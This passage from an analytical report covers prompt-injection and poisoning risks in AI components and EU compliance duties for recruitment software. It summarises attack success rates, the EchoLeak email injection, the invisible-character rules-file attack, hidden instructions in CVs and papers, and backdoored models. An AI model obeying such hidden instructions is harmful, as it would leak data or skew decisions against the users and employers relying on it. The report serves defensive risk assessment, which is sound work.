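| Public competition | Attackers saw the conversation, knew the target action and usually also had to keep the user from noticing | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Benchmark of 40 tasks | No added defences | 19.6% of runs on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
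| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, using a web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

These percentages measure different things. The competition's rates are shares of all attempts, including practice attempts that participants never submitted for judging. The figures for 15 or 200 attempts give the chance that at least one attempt works, which matters more for a product that an attacker can target repeatedly. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, but at least one succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

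An assessor cannot work out the success rate of repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so attacks probably succeeded quickly in some test cases and almost never in others. When the same model was writing code, all 200 attempts failed, so a result for one use of a model is weak evidence about another.

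Test results also depend on the choice of attacks. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) reports almost no successful attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but in the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. The web-search study used prepared templates with a dozen variations, whereas the competitors could watch a model's response and try something else. The models may also have differed, but resisting a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

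Attacks that work on one language model can also work on others, though unevenly. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Hiding which model a product uses would therefore not help much against someone who already had an attack that worked on a stronger model.

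Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since real attackers rarely see the user's conversation or know exactly which tools an agent has. They did not test attacks that span several exchanges. They add that an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, so even a rate below 1% can matter.

The newest models do much better. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. A manufacturer benefits only if its product uses such a model, and the recruitment software might run for years on the one it was built with. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection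 may never be fully solved.

### Do small-change tests represent real attackers?

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who may change an input only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that this assumption matches no specific security threat. In their example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants to get past software that detects copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will tolerate the result, so the change does not have to be small.

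Gilmer and colleagues would have testers start from what the attacker has to preserve. Someone pirating a match broadcast must keep it watchable. A malware writer must keep the program working, and no person needs to look at the file. A job applicant can write the whole CV from scratch, as long as it looks normal to a recruiter who opens it. The input doesn't have to be close to an original in any of these cases.

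Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that real attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort. A search of a public database of AI incidents found no case that involved gradients. They criticize research papers for measuring an attack by its number of queries and ignoring the human effort. If they are right, a manufacturer that spends its budget on defending against tiny calculated changes may be neglecting the crude tricks that attackers actually use.

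Carlini and colleagues reply that small-change tests measure a worst case, whoever the attacker may be. They concede that the small-change limit is narrow and does not perfectly match real threats, but find it useful because it is well defined. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone who deliberately searches for it may find it. They also argue that a model that cannot withstand small changes will almost certainly not withstand an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Ian Goodfellow, who led the 2014 work on the linear case, is an author of both the critique and the reply.

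The tests on real products support parts of each argument. Most of the cars withstood attacks that had worked on academic models, so an attack that fools a model on its own won't necessarily defeat the product easily. For Gmail, calculating an adversarial input would have been worth the effort to an attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that changing a few bytes to mislead the file-type model was easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner. They treat the number of changed bytes as only a rough measure of difficulty, because malware with a thousand changed bytes works just as well as malware with ten.

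For an image or file classifier, an assessor can use both a small-change test to measure how fragile the model is and a separate test that gives the attacker the freedom and budget of a real one. Language models largely lack the small-change test. Researchers could set artificial limits, such as a fixed number of added words, but they have mostly preferred to study attackers who can write anything. Rando and colleagues point out that robustness to small changes in images is still unsolved after a decade of work, even though that problem is exactly defined. Prompt injection has no comparable definition, which they argue makes it hard to tell whether a lower success rate reflects a safer model or weaker attacks.

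## How often are real products attacked in these ways?

The success rates measured so far show how often an attack works once someone tries it, but a risk assessor also needs to know how often anyone tries. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car theft by dividing the year's thefts by the number of cars on the road. Neither number is available for attacks on AI components, because there is no census of products that contain them and the public records of attacks mix crimes with researchers' demonstrations, accidents and warnings.

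### What the public records count

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It lists techniques that attackers could use and illustrates them with case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reports that ATLAS contains 170 techniques and 57 "real-world" case studies. ATLAS labels each case as either an incident or an exercise, and in an exercise the attackers are researchers or testers, so a "real-world" case need not involve a criminal. In one incident, in 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post abuse.

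Outsiders can propose case studies for ATLAS, so the total depends partly on who submits them. In May, MITRE (2026) announced a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which is more useful to an assessor than the total. In February, MITRE (2026) also used ATLAS to map the risks of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that sends emails and manages calendars. This kind of analysis describes what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has done it.

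The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. Many entries concern accidents, biased decisions or people using AI to deceive others. An attack on an AI component is recorded only if somebody noticed it and wrote about it. Apruzzese and colleagues found no attacks that used gradients in a database of this kind, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are uncommon, because a journalist would rarely have the technical detail needed to recognise one.

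The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts far more incidents, but its categories obscure attacks on AI. Its latest threat landscape report covers 8,257 incidents from 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026). ENISA (2026) classes 51.3% of them as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and 39.5% as unauthorised access. The report has chapters on cybercrime, state-linked groups, foreign information manipulation, politically motivated hackers and software vulnerabilities, but none on attacks on AI. If an intruder broke into an employer's server and changed a model's weights, ENISA would probably class the incident as unauthorised access.

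The totals are also unreliable for measuring trends. The previous edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and classed 17.8% of them, about 870, as intrusions. The newer edition counted roughly 3,260 cases of unauthorised access. Because the two periods overlap by six months, a change in what ENISA collected or how it sorted incidents probably explains much of the difference.

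Boutemeur and colleagues discuss AI as a target, and conclude from public evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. The most striking AI figure in their report is that more than 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly involved some use of AI. That figure comes from KnowBe4, which sells training against phishing, and it measures misuse of AI rather than how often anyone poisons or misleads a model.

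### Cases with a real attacker

Some attackers have used AI models to deliver ordinary malware. Boutemeur and colleagues report poisoned models on hosting sites and on the Python Package Index, a public library from which programmers download code. In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found three packages there that posed as tools for an AI service of the Chinese company Alibaba. When a program loaded a model file inside them, hidden code ran and collected information about the developer's computer. The packages had about 1,600 downloads in less than a day before the library removed them. The word "poisoned" is misleading here, because the file hid a malicious program and the model itself had not learned anything harmful.

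Criminals have a direct financial motive to attack face verification. In a case Chinese prosecutors made public in 2021, two people in Shanghai bought photographs of strangers and turned them into moving images. They used altered phones to send these to a tax authority's identity check in place of the camera's picture, then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). The case is old, but it is one of the clearest examples of criminals making money by giving a deployed model false input.

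Some researchers hide instructions in their papers, as some job applicants do in their CVs. In July 2025 reporters at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei searched for such instructions and found them in 17 research papers whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had used white or tiny text to ask AI tools for favourable reviews. It is unknown whether the hidden text changed any reviewer's decision.

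Other people publish text for chatbots to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33% of the time. A later academic test of four chatbots found a rate of about 5%, mostly on obscure questions with few reliable sources. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap, since NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread. The network did publish these articles, and chatbots have repeated some of its false claims, but it is less certain that its operators set out to influence chatbots as well as human readers.

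### Flaws that researchers found first

Security companies developed the best-known attacks of 2025 on office and programming assistants. Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it could send private information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers before Aim Labs published it in June 2025, and said no customers had been affected.

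Pillar Security demonstrated an attack called "Rules File Backdoor" on the programming assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Programmers give these assistants standing instructions in a configuration file, which they often share. Instructions written in the file in invisible characters could make the assistant add unsafe code to a project. The attack is an indirect prompt injection and, despite its name, does not change the model.

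These two cases prove that the attacks were possible in widely used products. They are not evidence that criminals carried out such attacks, so an assessor should use the cases to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, not how often attacks are attempted. Boutemeur and colleagues also mention Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Criminals did exploit a flaw in Langflow, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. It was a conventional flaw that let an outsider run code on the server without logging in or misleading a model.

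### What practitioners report

Surveys could fill some of the gaps, since they let companies report incidents anonymously without publishing them. In 2024 HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, reported that 77% of the companies it surveyed had identified a breach of their AI in the past year. This result cannot be turned into a rate for poisoning or adversarial attacks, because the survey covered only 150 people, HiddenLayer had an interest in a high number, and a "breach" of an AI system can be a stolen password.

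Academic surveys have been more useful for showing what attackers can reach. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how their organisations used AI, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. Each set of assumptions fitted some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have, such as details of the model or its training data. An assessor should therefore check what outsiders can see and change in a product before applying a paper's success rate to it.

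This uncertainty dates back to at least 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop of industry, academic, legal and government experts. At that time, attacks on modern machine-learning systems had mostly taken place in research settings, with some evidence of attacks by real hackers. The participants expected more attacks where defeating a model would bring a clear financial gain or give a state a strategic advantage. The face-verification fraud fits their prediction about financial gain.

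### Rare, or unnoticed?

The thin record has two plausible explanations. One is that few people attack AI components because other methods are easier. The other is that many attacks happen without anyone noticing or reporting them. The number of public incidents depends on all three of these factors:

$$\text{public incidents} = \text{attacks} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share of those made public}$$

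Suppose two attacks on a certain type of product became public last year. The invented figures below show two very different situations that could lead to that count.

| | Attacks are rare | Attacks stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that somebody notices | 50% | 5% |
| Share of those made public | 40% | 4% |
| Public incidents | 2 | 2 |

One reason to think these attacks are rare is that attackers usually break in by other means. In the 2025 threat landscape, Boutemeur and colleagues attribute about 60% of initial break-ins to phishing and 21.3% to software vulnerabilities. A thief who can obtain a recruiter's password has little reason to take months to poison a model. Researchers have also looked for some of these attacks and found none, as when Carlini and colleagues checked for attacks that used lapsed web addresses.

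That argument is weaker when the attacker wants a wrong answer rather than access to data. A stolen password lets someone read applications, but for an applicant who wants a higher score, it is easier to change the wording of the CV. The applicant already has permission to submit it, so no break-in appears in the logs.

Some attacks on AI models may have gone unnoticed. Ransomware gangs and hacktivists often announce their attacks, but someone who plants a backdoor in a model wants it to stay secret, and ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss it. Boutemeur and colleagues note that even conventional espionage campaigns typically come to light between six months and more than four years later. An attack on a model in 2025 could therefore be missing from every record published so far.

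People may also notice an attack without recognising it as one. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make face recognition harder. The person may be evading the system on purpose or may just be outdoors on a bright day. Likewise, a company whose model makes a strange mistake may blame poor training data, correct the mistake and file no security report.

Thorough searches can help distinguish the two explanations. They should find few attacks if attacks are rare, whereas each new search should turn up unreported cases if attacks are common but hidden. Nikkei's search found such cases, so the second explanation already looks better for instructions hidden in documents. These attacks cost almost nothing, and anyone who can submit a document can try one. For poisoned training data, the only comparable search cited here, by Carlini and colleagues, suggests that attacks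 are rare, but it was done three years ago and checked only one way of getting poisoned data into a few datasets.

A manufacturer can also measure how many attacks its own monitoring would notice by having testers attack the product without warning the staff who watch it. A year without alarms is reassuring if the staff catch eight of ten test attacks, but it is no evidence of safety if they catch none. The manufacturer could also keep old inputs and training records, and search them for signs of each new attack that researchers publish. Reporting duties across the industry would reduce the number of known attacks that companies keep to themselves, but they would not reveal attacks that nobody detects.

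The number of reported attacks also depends on whether a product's owner notices when one succeeds. A bank eventually learns that a fraudster has passed its face check because money is missing, but an employer may never learn that an applicant manipulated its CV-ranking software. If banks report many attacks on AI components and employers report none, the difference may be due more to detection than to attackers' lack of interest in employers. The comparison is imperfect because banks also attract more criminals.

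### How AI changes the cost of an attack

Past incidents are a good guide to future ones only if attacks stay about as difficult to carry out, and they are getting easier. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, warns that AI can lower the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete unaided was doubling in months. By 10 November, ENISA was describing AI as "industrialising" cyberattacks, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

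Cheaper attacks also make smaller targets worthwhile. Suppose a fraudster has a 10% chance of gaining €5,000 by manipulating one employer's recruitment software, which makes an attempt worth €500 on average. The fraudster would lose money on average if the attempt took a week of skilled work costing €2,000, but would profit if an AI agent could do the work for €100. The fraudster could then repeat the attack against every employer that uses the same software.

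Most current evidence that attacks are getting cheaper concerns conventional hacking, such as finding and exploiting bugs in code, so it does not show that attacks on models will make up a larger share of the total. If every method became ten times cheaper, phishing could still be the cheapest. Prompt injection may be an exception, because an AI agent can do the trial and error that people now do by hand and repeat it thousands of times. Manufacturers are also adding AI to office products, which gives attackers more targets.

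The European Commission observes that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. The gap could be wider still for models that need retraining. Musser and colleagues point out that retraining can make a model worse at its normal work, and that some flaws may have no feasible correction. They expect that developers may keep running systems with known weaknesses.

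The action plan is mainly about attacks carried out with AI, but it also calls for careful assessment of data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection under the AI Act. It creates no new duty for manufacturers. Its planned measures include guidance from ENISA on AI-powered threats, a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work by the end of 2026, and an EU capacity for evaluating AI models in 2027. These may improve defences, but they will not by themselves produce a count of attacks on AI components.

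An assessor should therefore treat a low count of attacks from 2025 as a starting point that may soon be out of date. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, to come close to the leading models' cyber capabilities within 9 to 12 months. If that is right, attackers will have models this capable by mid-2027, several months before the AI Act's strict requirements apply to recruitment software.

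## What do EU rules require manufacturers to assess?

A manufacturer has to assess the risk of these attacks even though nobody has reliable figures on how often they happen. For the recruitment software, this duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires the risk assessment, and the AI Act, which names the attacks.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the four kinds of attack described earlier, as well as model flaws.

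Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) requires the manufacturer to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and document the assessment. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI product that meets three conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) repeated this link in the AI Act as a new Article 42(3). The legislators explained in the preamble that they wanted to make the link more visible and that the relationship between the laws "should not be affected", so Article 42(3) is not a new exemption.

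The manufacturer of the recruitment software can therefore do one assessment for both laws. It also draws up one set of technical documentation and one EU declaration of conformity, the signed statement that a product meets the law.

### What the assessment must contain

The assessment must start from the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and the conditions in which it will run. For the recruitment software, one of those conditions is that strangers submit documents to it. The manufacturer then goes through 13 security requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, stating whether each one applies and, if so, how the product meets it. If a requirement does not apply, the manufacturer must explain why.

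None of the 13 mentions training data or models, so the manufacturer has to work out what they mean for an AI component. The right-hand column below gives possible, unofficial readings.

| Requirement in Annex I | Possible meaning for the recruitment software |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities on release | Testers know of no practical way to push an applicant up the list with hidden text |
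| Protection against changes the user has not authorised | The software detects altered weights or hiring criteria |
| Limited attack surfaces | The model reads only the parts of an application it needs |
| Reduced impact of an incident | The model cannot reject anyone without a recruiter |
| Records of relevant internal activity | The employer can see who changed the list of diplomas |

The first requirement covers exploitable vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as those an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Without that limit, the requirement would seem impossible for a machine-learning model to meet, because researchers can nearly always find some input that fools one. Hidden text that reliably raises an applicant's score would probably count as exploitable, but a sticker pattern that fools an academic model and never fools the car probably would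 not.

Manufacturers cannot set their own standard for acceptable risk. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, a product's level of cybersecurity must be appropriate to its risks. The company's risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs do not determine what is appropriate. If the available measures cannot reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This matters for AI components because some attacks on them have no complete defence. For example, a manufacturer that cannot stop hidden instructions from influencing the model could remove the model's ability to send rejection emails.

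Article 13 also requires due diligence on components from other companies, which here includes the pre-trained model. The Act's preamble lists four suggested checks: whether the component carries the CE marking (a manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU requirements), whether it gets regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it passes additional security tests. A backdoored model could easily pass all four unless the testers happened to try its trigger.

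The manufacturer must use the results of the assessment from planning through to maintenance. It must also update the assessment as needed while it supports the product, normally for at least five years. For software released in December 2027, support would normally last until at least December 2032. National authorities can fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

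### Three conditions for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements

Article 12(1) sets the conditions under which a high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

The first concerns the product, which must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity for its risks and meet whichever of the 13 requirements apply.

The second concerns the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities. These include testing the product regularly, fixing vulnerabilities without delay and keeping a software bill of materials, a formal list of the product's software components. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, so the list apparently does not have to include the datasets used to train a model. A manufacturer that wants to trace poisoned data would need to keep a separate record of those datasets.

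The third condition is that the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The standard form for the declaration has no entry for this. Its entries include the product's name, the manufacturer's address and the standards applied, and it has a space for additional information. Manufacturers would presumably put the evidence in the technical documentation and refer to it in the declaration. The European Commission can add entries to the form.

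This last condition makes the rule almost circular, because a manufacturer is credited with the AI Act's level of protection only if it demonstrates that level. The rule therefore saves manufacturers paperwork and a second procedure, but probably very little security work.

The link does not cover accuracy or robustness, which are also part of Article 15, so a manufacturer that has met all three conditions still has to show separately that its model is accurate and copes with ordinary faults. In the AI Act, robustness mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Researchers also use the word for resistance to adversarial attacks, which the Act treats as a cybersecurity matter. Under the Act, a camera that misreads a road sign has a robustness problem if the cause is dirt and a cybersecurity problem if the cause is an attacker's sticker, even though the weakness in the model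 may be the same.

### Can general security requirements cover poisoning?

A manufacturer could encrypt its files, control access and patch every software library, yet still sell a model that someone had already poisoned. The requirement to protect data from unauthorised changes covers data the product stores, transmits or processes, but the training data may never have been in the product. This is a serious objection to relying on general security requirements instead of a rule that names poisoning.

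The third condition largely resolves this legally. A company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard the Commission has recognised for this purpose) can presume that its product meets the parts of Annex I that the standard covers. That presumption does not extend to Article 15's level of protection, so a declaration that ignored poisoning would not meet the condition. The preambles of both laws support this. The European Commission's page on recital 77 shows that a product counts as compliant only in so far as the declaration demonstrates it. Article 13 also covers design and development, so the assessment includes the risk of a poisoned training set even if the training computers are not part of the product.

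The objection is stronger in practice. Article 15 sets no failure rate or minimum test and requires only measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. One company might test a purchased model for backdoors for a month while another accepts a letter from the supplier, and both might sincerely declare that they meet the required level. The draft standard on AI cybersecurity could reduce this variation.

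### Who checks the assessment

For most high-risk products, the procedure in Article 43 of the AI Act also covers the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. For example, a provider of recruitment software follows internal control, meaning it checks its own work and signs the declaration. Among the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may have to be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do so. If the AI system is part of a product such as a lift or a medical device, the provider follows the procedure in the law covering that product.

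Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical are an exception. When the AI Act would allow internal control for such a product, the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. Without this exception, a manufacturer could avoid an outside check of a sensitive security product by adding high-risk AI to it.

| Class | Examples | Check required |
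|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems, network management systems | An outside check, unless the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards, specifications or certification |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | An outside check or European certification |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | European certification if the Commission has required it, otherwise as for class II |

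A network management system might use AI as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Its manufacturer could assess the system itself under the AI Act but might need a notified body to assess its cybersecurity. A product's class depends on its core function, so recruitment software does not become an important product just because it contains a login module.

As a result, no independent organisation has to examine the recruitment software before it goes on sale. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment later, but by then employers may have used the software on thousands of applicants.

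### Products outside one law or both

| Product | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software that the employer installs | Applies | Applies |
| The same software as a stand-alone online service | Does not apply | Applies |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | Does not apply | Applies |
| Car with an AI sign reader | Does not apply | Does not apply directly |
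| Industrial machine with an AI safety component | Applies | Does not apply directly |
| Installed writing assistant that is not high-risk | Applies | Does not apply |

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the recruitment software depends largely on how it is delivered. Orrick reports that the Act generally does not cover software that runs remotely and that the customer only accesses. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) was less clear, because it described software as available "for download or remote access". A manufacturer that offers its product only through a web browser must still make it resist the attacks in Article 15 of the AI Act and manage risks under that Act, but it has no duty under Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act and cannot use the link between the two laws.

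Many products fall between these two cases. If an installed program depends on a model in the manufacturer's own cloud, the Cyber Resilience Act covers that cloud service. If another company owns the model and runs it as its own service, the Act generally does not cover the service, but the manufacturer still has to consider the risk of relying on it. The risk assessment chapter of the European Commission's draft covers external dependencies and integrated components together.

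The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because they have their own cybersecurity rules. A manufacturer of a high-risk diagnostic tool must show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act through the medical device procedure. This duty may shrink, because the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws such as the medical device rules already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply as well.

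Cars fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because vehicle approval rules already require a certified system for managing cybersecurity. The AI Act's requirements don't apply to them directly either, though legislators expect the vehicle rules to eventually adopt equivalent ones. Until then, neither law requires carmakers to assess the sticker attacks on road signs described earlier, but the vehicle rules may do so in general terms.

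The 2026 amendment put industrial machinery in a similar position under the AI Act. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Machines remain under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the link in its Article 12 covers only Article 15 of the AI Act, so it is unclear whether complying with the Cyber Resilience Act will count towards the new machinery requirements.

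Most AI products are not high-risk. Article 13 still requires a risk assessment for a product such as an installed email program with an AI spam filter, but the passage that names data poisoning and adversarial attacks covers only high-risk systems. However, the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a model's weakness. A manufacturer that knew of a working prompt injection and left it out of the assessment would struggle to defend the omission.

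### Attackers who have permission

Article 15 and the preambles refer to "unauthorised third parties", but some of the most likely attackers in the recruitment example have permission to use or change part of the system.

An applicant may submit a CV but has no permission to instruct the model, so a hidden instruction is probably an unauthorised attempt to alter the system's performance. An applicant who rewords a CV until it scores well is harder to classify, because choosing one's words is normal in a job application. An engineer at the supplier has permission to work on the weights and is not clearly a third party. However, the list in Article 15 describes attacks on training data and pre-trained components without specifying the attacker, and the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of risk does not depend on the attacker's identity either, so it is safer to include insiders.

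The clearest gap concerns changes made by the employer. If a manager edits the hiring criteria to exclude older applicants, the user has authorised the change and no security control has failed. Other parts of the AI Act and discrimination law may apply, but a cybersecurity assessment could omit this case without breaching either law.

### A list written before AI agents

The list in Article 15 reflects research on classifiers. It fits less well when a model can read email, remember earlier tasks and run commands. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model that obeys one hidden in a document has not clearly made the kind of "mistake" that defines an adversarial example. Retrieval poisoning does not clearly fit the data poisoning category either, because it leaves the training data untouched. The list also does not mention permissions, although much of the harm depends on what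 the product lets the model do.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers more than the attacks it lists. It first sets a general requirement to resist attempts to alter a system's use or outputs, which plainly includes using a hidden instruction to take over an agent. The list that follows only gives measures that the provider's solutions must include where appropriate. The Cyber Resilience Act adds some of the missing measures. Although it is a general law, it is more useful here than the AI Act because access control, limited attack surfaces and reduced impact suit an agent better than several items on the AI Act's list.

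The harder case is an agent that does damage without an attacker, for example by deleting files because it misunderstood a request. That is not an attack, but it may breach the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness or human oversight. The 2026 amendment left Article 15 unchanged and mentions "Agentic AI" only as an example in a list of technologies used to describe what a notified body is competent to assess.

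### When the duties begin

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including Articles 12 and 13 |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
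| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For nine days in December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to recruitment software but Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act will not. A manufacturer that launches such software in that period would apparently have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

The exemptions for older products matter more. Under the AI Act, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design does not change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act generally exempts products already on the market until someone substantially modifies them, though its reporting duties still apply. In its March draft, the European Commission treated every copy of a software version as on the market from the day the manufacturer first offered it. If that interpretation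 holds, a company could release recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to private employers for years without the assessment described here.

Changes to the product could end these exemptions, and AI components change often. The European Union treats a software update as substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, or if it increases the cybersecurity risk. A security fix that only reduces risk does not count. Fine-tuning the model on another year of applications might or might not count, because the purpose stays the same but the new records might be poisoned. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, reports that only the modified part of an older product has to comply. If that part is the model, the new duties would apply to the component that an attacker might have poisoned.

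### The July 2026 guidance

The Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick describes it as adopted, while the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reports that formal adoption must wait for versions in all EU languages. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it.

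It explains several matters that affect AI products, including remote software, updates and acceptable risk, but does not settle how the Cyber Resilience Act works with the AI Act. The March draft left that question to possible later guidance, and according to Orrick, the Commission still says only that such guidance may follow. The 2026 amendment may not fill this gap. It requires guidelines and joint standards for manufacturers who must follow both the AI Act and the product laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I, which do not include the Cyber Resilience Act.

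It is unclear whether a model's weights count as software. The Act defines software as computer code, and the draft explained that this generally means machine code or source code. Weights are numbers that code reads, so they are neither. This hardly matters for weights inside the recruitment software, because the manufacturer has to protect the product's data as well as its programs. But a supplier that sells only a file of weights could argue that it has not sold a product with digital elements. The buyer would then have to do its due diligence without a CE marking or a declaration from the supplier.

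Orrick reports that the guidance lets manufacturers reuse one assessment across a family of similar products if the differences do not affect cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the conditions remain unclear. For AI components, reuse would be risky even when two products contain the same model, because a model that resists attacks in one use may fail to resist them in another, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

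### The United Kingdom and the United States

Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has had binding security rules for consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, but these cover only passwords, the reporting of security problems and the length of support. A separate, voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in 2025, names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Companies can follow voluntary guidance from NIST, while binding duties depend on the sector. For example, makers of internet-connected medical devices must give the regulator a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials. A company that sells the same recruitment software in all three markets would therefore probably do the assessment because of EU law, and could use the British code to check for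 attacks that Article 15 does not name.

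## What should be assessed at each stage before release?

Article 13 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to use the risk assessment in six phases: planning, design, development, production, delivery and maintenance. It doesn't assign checks to any phase, so each manufacturer has to decide what to look for and when. The table shows one way to divide the pre-release work for the recruitment software.

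| Phase | Question | Asset at stake | Attack that becomes possible | Evidence to collect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Does this task need a model? | A fair ranking | Any attack that works only on models | Intended use, likely misuse, a comparison with simpler software | Use a model, narrow its task or do without |
| Design | What may the model read and do? | Hiring criteria, connected systems | Indirect prompt injection, retrieval poisoning | A map of data flows, a reason for each permission | Grant or refuse each source and permission |
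| Development | Where do the data and the model come from? | Fine-tuning records, pre-trained model | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Records of origin, supplier documents, training logs | Accept, clean or reject each one |
| Production | Is the model that ships the one that passed the tests? | Final weights, build computers | Swapping or altering the model | Attack tests on the finished product, matching file codes | Sign it or send it back |
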